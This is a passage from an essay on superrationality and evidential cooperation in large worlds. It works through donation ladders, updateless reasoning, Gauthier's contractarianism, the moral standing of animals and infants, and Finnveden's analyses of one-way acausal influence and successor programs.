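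That outcome is fragile, however, because player 10 gets nothing. She would do better to think harder about what player 9 will do, and if she does, player 11 has the same problem. Uncertainty about how far the others will take the argument might still save real players. The defection stops spreading at the first player who thinks her own giving raises the probability that her predecessor gives by more than 40 percentage points.

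Updateless players do not need to avoid thinking about one another. Each chooses a policy using a prior under which she is equally likely to be in any position, and she expects similar players to choose the same policy. The best policy, worth $4.97, is to give in every position except the last. When she learns she is player 2, she keeps to the policy and expects player 1 to do the same, and player 1 does give, so the defection never starts.

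Player 1 is the hard case because she knows she is giving up $2 and will get nothing in return. Her choice may be excellent evidence about what the other 99 players will do, but none of them can give her anything. She is like the person who pays Omega $100 after the coin comes up tails, except that the $5 goes to someone else rather than to another version of herself.

Player 1 might ask for an exemption. A policy that excuses both her and player 100 is worth $4.94, only three cents less than the best policy. But then player 2 would give without getting anything back, and she could ask for an exemption on the same grounds. Player 100's exemption doesn't cause this problem, because nobody is worse off for it.

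If the other players are updateless, it hardly matters to them whether player 1 is too, because they will give anyway and only player 2 loses if she refuses. Among players who update, her refusal is ruinous because of what everyone below her infers from it.

Whether player 1 should give depends on how she came to be first. If the organiser shuffled the names overnight, she could have committed to giving the evening before, when she had a 99 percent chance of having a predecessor. At that point, even someone who thinks only causes matter can see the appeal of a binding agreement among all the players. But if the list runs from strongest to weakest, or from earliest born to latest, there may never have been a time when she could have turned out to be player 57. She then has to choose as if she didn't know something she has always known, and decision theorists disagree about whether an agent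 should ignore that much.

### Should a strong civilisation spare a weak one?

Oesterheld thinks that in practice many ladders and trees will be hierarchies of power, in which the strong can help the weak with little effort but the weak cannot help the strong. His example, "Intergalactic relations", is a universe of civilisations that evolved in similar ways but at different times, so some are far more advanced than others. Most of them conceal themselves to some extent, and none knows which is the most powerful. You lead one of them and meet another for the first time. Its people have not yet learned to harness the energy of their star, and they suffer from diseases that your technology could cure instantly. Your advisers tell you that its defences are laughable and that you should destroy it and take its resources.

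The weaker civilisation cannot reward you for sparing it or punish you for destroying it. Oesterheld still thinks you should ignore your advisers, provided your decision correlates strongly enough with those of other civilisations. One of those civilisations may be as far ahead of you as you are ahead of the one you have just found.

To get from "someone may be above me" to "I should be kind to those below me", it is not enough that a stronger civilisation might exist. Let *g* be what you would gain by taking the weaker civilisation's resources, and *L* what you would lose if a stronger civilisation did the same to you. Let *q* be the probability that you will meet a stronger one, and *d* your acausal influence on what it does to you. If you care only about your own civilisation, you should spare the weaker one when

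*q* × *d* × *L* > *g*

Suppose your survival is worth 100 times as much to you as the resources you could take from a weaker civilisation. If you have a 20 percent chance of meeting a stronger civilisation, and sparing the weaker one makes the stronger one 10 percentage points more likely to spare you, then the expected benefit of sparing it is twice the value of the resources, and you should spare it. If the chance of meeting a stronger civilisation is only 5 percent, the expected benefit is half the value of the resources, and you should not. The argument works best when the stronger side has little to gain and the weaker side could lose everything. It might also justify curing the weaker civilisation's diseases, if that takes few of your resources and you might one day need similar help.

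Finding that you are stronger than someone else is weak evidence that you are the strongest of all. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations and you meet them at random. If you have met 99 and were stronger every time, you are the strongest of a random hundred, and the chance that this hundred includes the strongest of the thousand is only 10 percent. But *q* depends both on whether a stronger civilisation exists and on whether one will ever reach you. If nobody has disturbed you for a billion years, you have some reason to think that nobody will.

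The size of *d* is harder to estimate because it depends on which decisions count as similar to yours. Oesterheld compares this with a difficulty in Kant's ethics, where you ask whether everyone could act on the rule behind your action, and the answer depends on how you state the rule. He suspects that the question about correlation, unlike Kant's, has a correct answer, but nobody yet has a general method for finding it. You can at least rule out some self-serving answers. If you decide to spare only civilisations at least as advanced as your own, you should expect a stronger civilisation that reasons as you do to spare only those at least as advanced as itself, which excludes you.

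A more worrying possibility is that the stronger civilisation knows more about its rank than you know about yours. You are sparing the weak while unsure whether anyone is above you, but a civilisation powerful enough to survey all the others may know that nobody is above it, which puts it in player 1's position. Your choice is then poor evidence about its choice, unless it is updateless. If the second most powerful civilisation can work this out, it may also lose its reason to be kind, and defection could spread downwards as it does on the ladder. The inference is most convincing for civilisations that know little about their rank, and the civilisation that can do the most damage may well know more about its rank than any other.

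Oesterheld suggests this might be a reason for civilisations to hide. If yours hides, others are more likely to hide too, and then nobody finds out who would win a fight. If they all advertised their power, the strongest would realise it had nothing to fear.

Simulations are another hierarchy of power, in which it may be much harder to learn that you are at the top. People who run a simulated world can do what they like to its inhabitants, who can do very little in return. But it is difficult to think of an observation that would prove to the simulators that nobody is simulating them. Oesterheld cites the writer Paul Almond's 2010 proposal that a civilisation could run many simulations and treat the inhabitants kindly, perhaps even giving them an afterlife. By evidential reasoning, this would make it more likely that the civilisation is itself simulated, and by kind simulators. The choice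 may be negligible evidence about whether the civilisation is simulated, because if simulated civilisations vastly outnumber the others, it is probably simulated whatever it decides. But the choice could still be evidence about how kind its own simulators are.

### Helping agents whose world you do not care about

Help can be one-sided for reasons other than power. Oesterheld imagines a man called Luca who cares mainly about conscious experiences and believes that ordinary computation cannot produce consciousness. Luca also believes that many computable universes (ones a computer could in principle simulate in full) exist alongside ours. He thinks nobody in them is conscious, so he doesn't care what happens there. But their inhabitants can reason about problems like the prisoner's dilemma, since calculating probabilities doesn't require consciousness.

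Luca has used a supercomputer in his basement to work out what some of these inhabitants want. They may well care about what happens in universes like ours, and he has found ways to promote their values here while sacrificing very little of his own. They can do nothing for him in return, because he doesn't care what happens in their universes. Oesterheld argues that Luca should help them anyway, because if he does, it is more likely that other agents, including some he cannot help, are promoting his values in places he does care about.

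Luca therefore needs other agents to be in the same position toward him as he is toward the inhabitants of the computable universes. They must live somewhere that matters to him, know roughly what he values, and be able to promote it without expecting anything from him. Suppose these agents could together advance his values by 50 units, and helping the computable universes sets them back by one unit. He should help if doing so makes each agent more than two percentage points more likely to help him. The one unit must include the loss to his values when other people who share them make the same choice, which may be far larger than the loss from his choice alone.

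He can't count the help he would get from agents he is able to help as a reason to help the computable universes. He could cooperate with all of those agents and still refuse to help the computable universes, and similar agents would then presumably refuse to help those who can't help them. By refusing, he risks losing only the help of agents he can't help. If there are hardly any such agents, or if their choices have little to do with his, his reason to help is weak.

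The less an agent cares about what happens elsewhere, the less it can gain in this way. Luca cares about every universe that contains consciousness, so a great many agents could help him. Someone who cares only about her own world may be able to help as many others as Luca can, but no distant agent can help her, so she is in player 1's position however weak she is.

Knowledge can also be one-sided. In another of Oesterheld's examples, some universes have very simple laws of physics and others have complicated ones. People in a complicated universe may have good reason to believe in many universes, because a theory on which every set of laws exists somewhere can be simpler than a description of their own laws. People in a simple universe have less reason to believe this, so they may cooperate only with one another. Oesterheld thinks that people in the complicated universes should still promote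 the values of those in the simple ones, because there may be others they don't know about who could do the same for them.

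## Which agents does this reasoning leave out?

Superrational cooperators can have reason to help agents who will never help them, but they do not have reason to help everyone. The philosopher David Gauthier defends a stricter theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He also starts with agents who pursue only their own goals, and concludes that they should sometimes pass up a gain to benefit others, but only others who can give them enough in return to make it worthwhile.

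### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier's agents know who they are and what they own, and they take no interest in one another's welfare. He recommends that they avoid the losses of a one-off prisoner's dilemma by becoming *constrained maximisers*. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan even when she could gain by cheating, but only if the plan would leave her better off than if everyone acted alone, and about as well off as a fair bargain would. She must also expect to gain from it given the people she is actually dealing with, so she doesn't cooperate with cheats.

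A selfish person has reason to become a constrained maximiser because other people can sometimes tell whether she would cheat. Suppose two constrained maximisers get $3 each by working together, and anyone who works alone gets $1. A cheat gets $4 if her partner fails to spot her and $1 if he does. If partners spot cheats with probability *r* and always recognise honest people, a cheat gets $4 − $3*r* on average, which is less than $3 when *r* is above one third. This argument applies the hitchhiker's reason for being someone who pays the driver to a whole society.

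The argument doesn't protect people who can't spot cheats, or people who have too little to offer, however perceptive they are. Suppose a village can save $10,000 a year by dumping its waste in a river, at a cost of $200,000 to a poor village downstream. The villagers downstream refuse to trade with anyone who pollutes their water. By this argument, the upstream village should stop dumping if their trade is worth $15,000 a year to it, but carry on if their trade is worth $8,000, whether the damage downstream is $200,000 or $2 million. Gauthier does forbid people to better themselves by making others worse off, but only between people who mean to cooperate.

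Gauthier's theory is a form of *contractarianism*, which derives moral rules from an agreement that self-interested people would make. Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, argues that it leaves out babies and animals because they lack power. On his account, people have reason to take a being into account only if it can harm them in ways they want to prevent, or benefit them in ways they can't easily get by force. The inability to make agreements can't be the reason, he points out, since the agreement is hypothetical for everybody. Gauthier accepted the exclusion, writing in a sentence Eggers quotes that animals, the unborn and people born with serious disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century founder of this tradition, had gone further and left mothers free to nourish a newborn or abandon it.

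Even the people Gauthier's account covers may wonder why they should keep a bargain nobody made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* cites Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. Gauthier's defence is that imagining the bargain shows what rationality requires. But the result depends on what we imagine the bargainers know. If they did not know which village they would live in, they would ban the dumping. Gauthier lets them know, and we can't decide from selfishness alone whether he is right to. His account fits much of ordinary life, in which people keep their word to those they need, but it offers the least to people who are most in need of protection.

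Gauthier revised the theory in 2013 and stopped treating morality as the outcome of a bargain. His new rule favours the arrangement that maximises the smallest share any party gets of its possible gains from cooperation. Someone whose cooperation adds nothing still has no claim under this rule.

### Helping only those who cooperate

If the upstream village lay somewhere along a very long river, it could have the same reason to stop dumping as a strong civilisation has to spare a weak one. Suppose there is an even chance of a similar village further up, and that keeping the water clean makes that village 20 percentage points more likely to do the same. Clean water is also worth $200,000 to the village deciding whether to dump, so its expected benefit from stopping is ½ × 0.2 × $200,000 = $20,000, twice the $10,000 it saves by dumping. The downstream village would then get clean water even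 though it still has nothing to offer in return.

Oesterheld therefore excludes far fewer agents than Gauthier does. He thinks an agent can safely refuse to help those who do not cooperate superrationally at all. A superrational cooperator knows that this rule will not exclude her, so she loses nothing if similar agents adopt it too. He thinks any rule that also excludes some cooperators is risky. If a cooperator looks for such a rule to benefit herself, she should expect similar agents to do the same, and some of their rules will exclude her.

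A green-eyed agent's rule of helping only green-eyed cooperators fails just as Dennis's exemption for his own name did. Brown-eyed cooperators could help her, and her choice is evidence about whether they will. The cooperators-only rule also favours those who adopt it, but it excludes only agents who never cooperate superrationally, so she loses no superrational help by leaving them out. They may still be worth helping for ordinary reasons, such as trade or friendship.

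Some rules that look more principled than one based on eye colour fail in the same way. An updateless agent might decide to help only other updateless agents, because ordinary evidential agents stop giving once they learn they are at the top of a donation ladder. But evidential agents who don't know their position do give. If their choices correlate with hers, her excluding them is evidence that they are excluding agents whose decision theory differs from their own.

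Besides non-cooperators, you can safely leave out agents you have no way of helping, since you have nothing to withhold from them. A rule that excludes some cooperators can also be worth following if nearly everyone does better when all agents follow their own version of it. Helping only those whose values you understand may be such a rule.

A harder case is an agent that would cooperate if it had thought of superrationality, a term Hofstadter coined only in 1983. Under a rule of helping only cooperators, a civilisation that hasn't yet had the idea counts as a non-cooperator. Once it has the idea, it has nothing left to lose from excluding latecomers. But an agent that chose its policy without knowing whether it would have the idea early or late might want to include them, because help can be worth a great deal to a young civilisation. Whether the cooperators-only rule is safe therefore depends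 partly on how much an agent knows when it adopts the rule.

Correlation between agents comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between cooperators and everyone else. Oesterheld notes that two AI systems built on the same decision theory may correlate more strongly than two humans, even if both pairs have some reason to cooperate. Between two players, stronger correlation justifies larger sacrifices to help the other. He leaves open whether this also holds in complicated networks, and whether cooperators would form clusters with the agents they correlate with most. If they did, and agents who share values also correlated most strongly, the members of each cluster would have little to trade with each other.

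### Five conditions on an agent's values

Even if you are a cooperator, others have a reason to help you only if your values make a trade possible. Oesterheld lists five conditions for this.

This reasoning leaves out agents who care only about their own acts or experiences, and not about the state of the world. For example, if someone's entire morality is never to tell a lie, and she does not mind how often other people lie, nothing that happens elsewhere can serve her values. Oesterheld thinks that few people are like this. In a 2014 survey he cites, 44.1 percent of philosophers described themselves as deontologists or virtue ethicists, who judge acts by rules or by character, and only 23.6 percent as consequentialists, who judge them by results. Yet 68.2 percent would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 7.6 percent would not. Most people who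 refuse to kill also want there to be fewer murders, and other agents can help with that.

The reasoning also leaves out agents who don't care about the places where other cooperators might be, such as egoists and people who care only about their own planet. Oesterheld uses charity as a hint of how common such limits are. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to save children far away. This suggests that concern weakens with distance but doesn't disappear, and distant cooperators can further even a weak concern.

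Others must also be able to work out what you value. They might fail to help a species whose idea of a good life is so intricate that the slightest mistake makes the result worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile in roughly this way. A mind that had learned all of them except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld agrees up to a point, but he would still much prefer that world to one full of suffering. He adds that cooperators don't have to satisfy one particular set of values. A slightly mistaken attempt to help one civilisation may help another if the values of different civilisations lie close together, but it helps nobody if those values form small clusters with nothing in between.

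The reasoning also leaves out agents that no one can help. Oesterheld invents the Namuhs, an intelligent species that thinks about superrationality even more readily than humans do. They care only about real Namuhs, not simulated ones, and Namuhs could not exist under our laws of physics, so we would have no way to do anything for them. He also imagines civilisations of brilliant mathematicians who want only new and interesting theorems, but they would probably have already proved any theorem we could send.

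Finally, cooperation has to leave everyone better off than if each had pursued its own goals. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. They rule separate universes with 100 tons of steel each. Any steel the queen turns into staples can't become paperclips, so neither gains by cooperating. They may even lose, depending on how much they can make from a given amount of steel. In the table below, *t* is the number of tons a monarch puts into one product.

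| Boxes from *t* tons | Paperclips if each monarch makes only their own product | Paperclips if both split their steel equally |
|---|---|---|
| 100*t* | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| *t*² (efficiency rises with output) | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000√*t* (efficiency falls with output) | 10,000 | about 14,100 |

The figures for staples are the same. Oesterheld expects situations with nothing to gain to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others. Many goals are also more compatible than paperclips and staples. For example, the citizens of one society can be both happy and virtuous.

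An agent can satisfy all five conditions without any power to help or harm anyone. This is the main difference from Gauthier, whose boundary depends on that power.

### Infants, animals and other beings that do not choose

Neither a newborn baby nor a hen decides whether to cooperate. Under Gauthier's theory, others have no reason to consider the hen because it has too little power. Oesterheld's boundary excludes both because they are not superrational cooperators. They can gain from other agents' cooperation only if some cooperator cares about them.

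This may still protect them considerably. Oesterheld's art lover does not care about the wild animals in her world, but she relieves their suffering because distant cooperators dislike it, so the animals benefit from a trade between other parties.

Contractarians have long argued about protection of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who will make an agreement with Jane only if she also recognises duties to his dog, Rosko. Rosko then has moral standing of his own, so if Jane hurts him, she wrongs him as well as Bob. Julia Tanner objected in 2013 that such standing depends on what the people making the agreement happen to care about. They might protect only some kinds of animal, and only when doing so requires little sacrifice.

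How much protection this gives depends on whether a concern counts only if everyone shares it. Eggers discusses G. R. Grice, who argued in 1967 that children under ten have too little bargaining power to get rights of their own, but that adults who care about them will insist on rules to protect them. The German contractarian Peter Stemmer replied that the only relevant interest all adults share is in having a next generation to take over from them, and that this is not enough to support a general ban on hurting or killing children. Eggers thinks Stemmer is wrong to count only shared interests. If I want the cherries in your garden and you want the pears in mine, we can trade even though we want different things. In the same way, people who love children or animals can bargain for their protection with people who don't.

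Eggers's point carries over to superrational cooperation, which works best between agents who want different things. The outcome also depends on how many cooperators care about a given being and how much. Infants may have many advocates, since a species that raises its young probably cares about them, but an animal that nobody finds appealing may have few. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues more optimistically that contractarianism can require decent treatment for many animals, though it may give some beings more standing than others.

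Unlike hens, many people with serious disabilities can cooperate. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that most disabled people can contribute to society, or could with some accommodation. For the rest, he proposed insurance that everyone pays for equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who know they are healthy have no selfish reason to pay as much as those who are already disabled. They would agree to equal premiums only if they did not yet know their own condition, but Gauthier's bargainers do know it.

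### Cooperation between sadists

Cooperators can also want others to suffer. Oesterheld imagines a donation game between twenty sadists who enjoy only torturing people. Omega pays them in hours with a victim instead of dollars. With the same numbers as the original game, each sadist would get five hours if they all defect and 38 if they all cooperate, so cooperation would raise the total from 100 hours of torture to 760.

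A sadist who wants as much torture as possible should cooperate if her choice correlates strongly enough with the other players' choices, even though morally she ought to defect. Nobody in the game cares about the victims, so their suffering doesn't affect the result.

Oesterheld uses the case to answer an objection. Some philosophers believe that all fully rational agents would discover the same moral truths, in which case cooperators would already share values and have little to offer one another. He replies that a decision theory is a method for achieving goals, and that sadists can use it as well as anyone. He also points out that Yudkowsky and the researcher Brian Tomasik both take non-causal reasoning seriously but have very different values.

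In a larger population, the victims might have allies. If the sadists want help from cooperators who hate torture, they have a reason to torture less. But those cooperators would then have some reason to promote the sadists' goals too. The outcome depends on how much each side's goals count and how much each would lose by giving up what the other hates.

### Why including more values is not always better

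CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* argues against including as many value systems as possible, even if helping more kinds of agent means that more kinds help you. Other cooperators will give your goals only a share of their attention, and that share shrinks as more value systems join.

Understanding what others want also takes time. Suppose every agent has 300 hours to spend on other agents' goals and needs ten hours to learn what any one value system requires. An agent who helps three other value systems has 270 hours left for helping, while one who helps twenty has 100. If all the value systems are equally common and everyone follows the same rule, each agent's values receive on average as many hours of help as she gives, so they get more when everyone helps three than when everyone helps twenty. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would lose no time to learning and would do best to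 include everyone. Humans should include a new value system only when they expect large gains from trading with the agents who hold it.

This also undermines the wager that we should act as though superrationality works because, if it does, our choices influence vastly more agents. CLR replies that we would then also have to divide our attention among more value systems. Oesterheld, in a comment on the post, defends a narrower wager. Suppose that on one view of correlation, I correlate with ten agents who share my values and none who don't, while on another I correlate with a million who do and 200,000 who don't. My choice matters far more to my values if the second view is true, so I should give that view more weight. But even on that view, five agents share my values for every one who doesn't. If my influence on all of them is equal, cooperating serves my values better only if each agent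 can do more than five times as much for the other side's values as for its own.

CLR advises cooperating mainly with value systems we already encounter on Earth, since we know best how to help those. Civilisations with utterly alien values would presumably follow the same rule and help the values they know. Most cooperators could gain from this, even though each leaves out many others. Those whose values hardly anyone knows would lose out. CLR suggests that simple views such as utilitarianism are probably familiar in many places and parochial ones in few, so a utilitarian who finds the rule attractive should consider whether it appeals to her because it favours her own values.

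### Superrationalizing

Unlike Dennis, who knew that he was exempting himself, she might be *superrationalizing*, a term that CLR credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. It means being guided by a different rule from the one you think you are following. You may believe you chose a rule because it is best for everyone, when you really chose it because it suits your own values. Similar agents will then choose rules that suit theirs, and you won't get the help you were counting on.

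CLR illustrates this with two imaginary value systems. Straightforwardists want things that most cooperators also want, so they decide that everyone should simply do what benefits many, without thinking hard about unusual values. Complicatedists have rare priorities and worry that others will overlook them, so they devote themselves to protecting rare value systems. Each group expects others to follow its example, but it chose its approach only because of how common its own values are. Agents in other situations don't share that reason, so neither group has much evidence that others will act as it does.

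Generosity can go wrong in a similar way. The Complicatedists might put all their effort into a popular project that does nothing for their own values, trusting that more careful cooperators elsewhere will look after them. But if even the Complicatedists never check whether they are well placed to help a rare value system, they have little reason to expect that anyone else will. CLR thinks projects that also serve one's own values may be safer, because one loses less if the reasoning is faulty. Favoring such projects disadvantages agents whose goals overlap with few others.

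Deceiving other people doesn't solve the problem either. In ordinary cooperation, someone can profit from seeming helpful while doing very little, as Gauthier's cheats do when nobody sees through them. Distant agents never see what a superrational cooperator does, so she can't gain by impressing them. Oesterheld concludes that only a sincere attempt to help is evidence that others are making one too. The same applies to promises that one will probably never have to keep. Someone might resolve to study an obscure value system if she rolls five sixes in a row, a chance of one in 7,776. If she would back out when the fifth six came up, she should expect similar agents to back out as well.

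## Whom should you help when influence is unequal or one-way?

Acausal influence is an estimate that each agent makes from what it knows, so two agents who reason alike but know different things may disagree about it. I might think my choice is strong evidence about yours while you think yours is no evidence about mine. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that each agent's choice is equally good evidence about the other's. For cases where it isn't, Lukas Finnveden (2023), in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, concludes that an evidential agent should help people who think they can influence it, who may not be the people it can influence.

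His example has three players. Alice has one button that sends $3 to Bob and another that sends $3 to Carol. Each costs her $1 to press, and she can press both. Bob and Carol have similar buttons for paying the other two. Alice thinks she has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob thinks he has an influence of 0.5 on Carol, and Carol thinks she has an influence of 0.5 on Alice. Each player thinks they have no influence on the remaining player.

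If Alice pays Carol, who can influence her, and Bob also pays the person who can influence him, he pays Alice. Bob would pay Carol instead if he and Alice each paid the person they can influence.

| Alice pays | Matching choice by Bob | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Bob pays Carol | −$1.00 |
| Carol | Bob pays Alice | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |
| Both | Bob pays both | 0.5 × $3 − $2 = −$0.50 |

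If all three pay the person who can influence them, each ends up $2 richer. They would also end up $2 richer if they all paid the person they can influence, since the money would go round the circle the other way. But Alice would then get her money from Carol, and nothing Alice does is evidence about what Carol will do, so Alice would have no reason to pay.

Alice should act as she would like Bob to act. She wants Bob to help people who can influence him, so she should help people who can influence her. Finnveden thinks the same reversal applies when agents are unsure who exists. Alice has more reason to help distant agents who think she probably exists than to help those she thinks probably exist.

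The chain of influence has to either return to where it started or continue forever, with each agent able to influence the next. If Carol could influence nobody, she would gain nothing by paying Bob. Bob would pay Alice only to influence Carol, so he would keep his money, and then Alice would have no reason to pay Carol. Giving unravels in the same way on the donation ladder when each agent knows her own position.

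### How influence comes to run one way

Influence can become one-way simply because of the order in which people learn things. In another of Finnveden's cases, the three players sit in a circle facing inwards, with Carol on Alice's right and Bob on Alice's left. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before choosing, each player learns whether that person paid. To start, someone picks a player at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to tell them "paid" or "didn't pay".

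By the time Alice chooses, she has heard what Carol did, so she can learn little more about it from her own choice and has little influence on Carol. She has heard nothing about Bob, so she has a good deal of influence on him, although her money would go to Carol. She should still pay if paying makes Bob more than ten percentage points more likely to pay, because only Bob can send her anything. In a circle of three, there is a one-in-three chance that Alice heard only the result of the coin toss, which leaves her some influence on Carol. That chance would be smaller in a bigger circle.

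Finnveden thinks Alice should probably pay even if she hears that Carol kept her money, since the argument for paying is the same whatever Carol did. But he notes that if Alice does the opposite of what Carol did, Bob hears something different from what Alice heard, which may make his choice less like hers.

Influence could also be unequal for reasons other than evidence. If there is no fact of the matter about how strongly two agents' decisions are linked, and each agent has only its own probabilities, Finnveden sees no obvious reason for those probabilities to match. Two careful reasoners might start from different rules of thumb and never converge.

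Apart from the seating example, Finnveden's results depend on excluding prediction. He assumes that nothing Alice does changes what Bob believes or observes, except through her influence on the one choice Bob is making. He also assumes that their choices correlate only because each thinks the other may be following a similar procedure. His results therefore apply to ECL but not to acausal trade.

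### What should a successor care about?

An agent may be able to hand over its later decisions by writing a program to act for it or by changing how it reasons. Finnveden argues that when nobody is predicting anybody, an evidential agent would not hand them over to an updateless evidential agent, even though updateless agents do better in problems like Transparent Newcomb.

Suppose Alice and Bob each pick a program, and the two programs then play a prisoner's dilemma on their behalf. Each program can spend $1 of its owner's money to send the other owner $10. Alice and Bob can each pick either a program that always defects or an updateless evidential agent that chooses using its owner's prior. Alice is almost certain that two updateless programs would make the same choice, and she thinks Bob is equally likely to pick either program. But she thinks her own pick is no evidence about which program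 Bob picks or what his program will do.

If Alice picks the updateless program, it will pay. Under her prior, paying is worth about ½ × $10 − $1 = $4 to her, and refusing is worth about nothing, because Bob's program would then refuse too.

But Alice's own calculation favors the defecting program if Bob's updateless program would also pay. She can then expect $5 from Bob's side whichever program she picks, and she keeps $4 of this on average with the updateless program and all $5 with the defecting one. If she and Bob both choose this way, they get nothing, whereas two updateless programs would have earned them $9 each.

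Alice and the updateless program have the same goals and the same prior, but they are evaluating different choices. The program's decision to pay is excellent evidence about what a similar program will do, while Alice's decision to deploy such a program is not. So the successor she wants is not an updateless evidential agent, at least in the most natural sense of the term. But if Alice and Bob could see which program the other had picked, a cooperative program might win cooperation in return, and Finnveden thinks it would be a much better choice than the defecting one.

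Alice would still want her successor to cooperate with somebody. Suppose a third person, Dora, is also picking a program, and Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Dora's pick. If $1 again buys $10 for the other person, a program that pays Dora is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 to Alice. So she would want a program that pays Dora but not Bob, even if the program reasons much more like Bob's program than like anything Dora would build. In general, Finnveden expects an evidential agent to want a successor that helps those the agent was correlated with when it chose the successor, and that ignores any correlations the successor itself acquires.

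This resembles the limit on causal agents, whose commitments to cooperate cover only copies made after they commit. An evidential agent can include more agents, since it also counts those it is correlated with but cannot affect. But it too settles whom its successor will help when it hands over, and the arrangement excludes agents that come to resemble the successor later. An agent that was updateless from the start would have no such cutoff.

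### Is it worth finding out who influences whom?

Alice's estimate of 0.5 might be an average of two possibilities, and she may be able to find out which is true. Finnveden adds three buttons to the original game, each costing $0.10 to press. Button *a* reveals whether Alice has complete influence on Bob or none, button *b* does the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and button *c* for Carol's influence on Alice. The two answers are equally likely for each button, and the three buttons' answers are independent. The players commit to a full policy before pressing any button.

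Pressing button *a* wastes money, though it looks like the right choice because Alice's only reason to pay Carol is her influence on Bob.

| Alice's policy | What she spends on average | What she gets from Bob on average | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Press *a*, and pay Carol only if Alice influences Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Press *c*, and pay Carol only if Carol influences Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |
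| Press both, and pay Carol only if both are true | $0.45 | $0.75 | $0.30 |

In the second row, Alice saves $1 half the time. But if she influences Bob, he adopts the matching policy of paying Alice only if he influences Carol, which is true only half the time. Alice now gets $3 only when both *a* and *b* come up positive, a one in four chance worth $0.75.

In the third row, Bob's matching policy is to pay Alice only if she influences him, and he presses *a* to find out whether she does. He therefore pays whenever she influences him and keeps his money only when her choice made no difference to him. Alice saves $1 half the time without losing anything her choice could have brought her. The last row, which Finnveden does not work out, shows that once Alice has pressed *c*, also pressing *a* only makes things worse.

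So under these assumptions, an evidential agent will give something up to learn who can influence it, and will help only those people. It has no use for learning whom it can influence, unless that is evidence about who can influence it.

Finnveden compares this to a market where people enter a room with goods, trade them on credit, and must settle their debts before they leave. Alice's influence on Bob works much as if she valued Bob's goods more highly, since it gives her more at stake in what he does. For her own goods to go to the right person, Alice has to know who values them most. She doesn't have to know whose goods she would most like, as long as the people who have them know. Learning this herself would mostly shift bargaining power from one person to another, which on average helps nobody and hurts people who dislike risk.

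He still calls the result "quite wild". It seems to imply that we could use our first instinct about whom we can influence to decide how much to care about acausal cooperation, and never think about the question again. He doubts that this is quite right and takes some comfort from cases in which influence is equal in both directions.

In one such case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Each can first buy a button press that shows whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or only 0.1. Sending the money is worthwhile if the influence is above one third. Suppose both think there is an 80 percent chance that it is 0.5. Sending without checking is then worth 0.8 × $0.50 − 0.2 × $0.70 = $0.26, while checking first and sending only if the influence is high is worth $0.40 minus the price of the button press. Both should therefore check if the press costs less than $0.14. Common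 sense and Finnveden's rule agree here because Alice's influence on Bob is the same as Bob's influence on Alice.

If the two start with different probabilities, they can also bet on the answer. Suppose Alice puts the chance that the influence is high at 10 percent, and Bob puts it at 50 percent. If both pay only when it is high, the deal is worth $0.05 to Alice and $0.25 to Bob, before the cost of the button. If Bob instead pays only when it is *low*, which Alice thinks is very likely, her expected gain rises to $0.17, while Bob's stays at $0.25. Finnveden doesn't find this alarming, since people with different beliefs can bet on anything.

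### Which evidence spoils the arrangement?

Finnveden suggests two things that pressing a button to reveal whether someone is influential could represent. Alice may know which kinds of reasoning her own choices correlate with, but be unsure which kind Bob uses. Or she may fully understand how Bob reasons but be confused about correlation itself, in which case pressing the button represents a long period of philosophical reflection. The second kind of uncertainty is a problem for probability theory, which ordinarily assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows.

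Alice must also leave out her own choice when she estimates Carol's influence on her. If Alice takes into account that she has decided to pay, her decision is certain whatever Carol does, so she estimates Carol's influence as zero and loses her reason to help. Bob, reasoning the same way, loses his reason to help Alice.

Other evidence *e* does no such damage on average. Carol's influence on Alice is the probability that Alice pays if Carol pays, minus the probability that Alice pays if Carol refuses:

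P(Alice pays | Carol pays) − P(Alice pays | Carol refuses)

Each of these is an average over what *e* might turn out to be. If prediction plays no part, Carol's choice doesn't change the probability of any value of *e*, so both averages use the same weights, and the difference becomes

Σ<sub>e</sub> P(*e*) × [P(Alice pays | Carol pays, *e*) − P(Alice pays | Carol refuses, *e*)]

This is the average influence Carol will turn out to have once Alice has seen *e*. With button *c*, it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, as before. The evidence affects when Alice helps Carol, but does not make her neglect Carol overall.

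All this concerns agents that can commit to a policy or design their successors. An ordinary evidential agent has to leave later choices to her later self, who will help only those who can influence that later self. Finnveden argues that Alice today will therefore want a piece of evidence mainly when it helps show who can influence both her present and later selves. Her later self won't act on evidence that shows only who can influence Alice today, and Alice today doesn't want her later self to act on evidence that shows only who can influence that later self.

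Such an agent may even turn down free information. The information could make Alice's later self correlate with strangers, whom she would then help at Alice's expense, or break a correlation with people who would have helped. Alice and Bob might also have agreed to help each other when each had an even chance of becoming powerful, but the agreement would fail once Alice knew that she was the powerful one. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden describes this as a loss of power, since evidential agents can influence only what they haven't yet learned. He knows of no fully specified decision theory that is immune to this kind of harm.

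### The terms of a deal between two agents

Two sides can be unequal in ways other than influence. One may have to give up far less than the other to provide the same help, or may have far more agents. In *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Finnveden asks when two such sides can make a deal that each has reason to keep.

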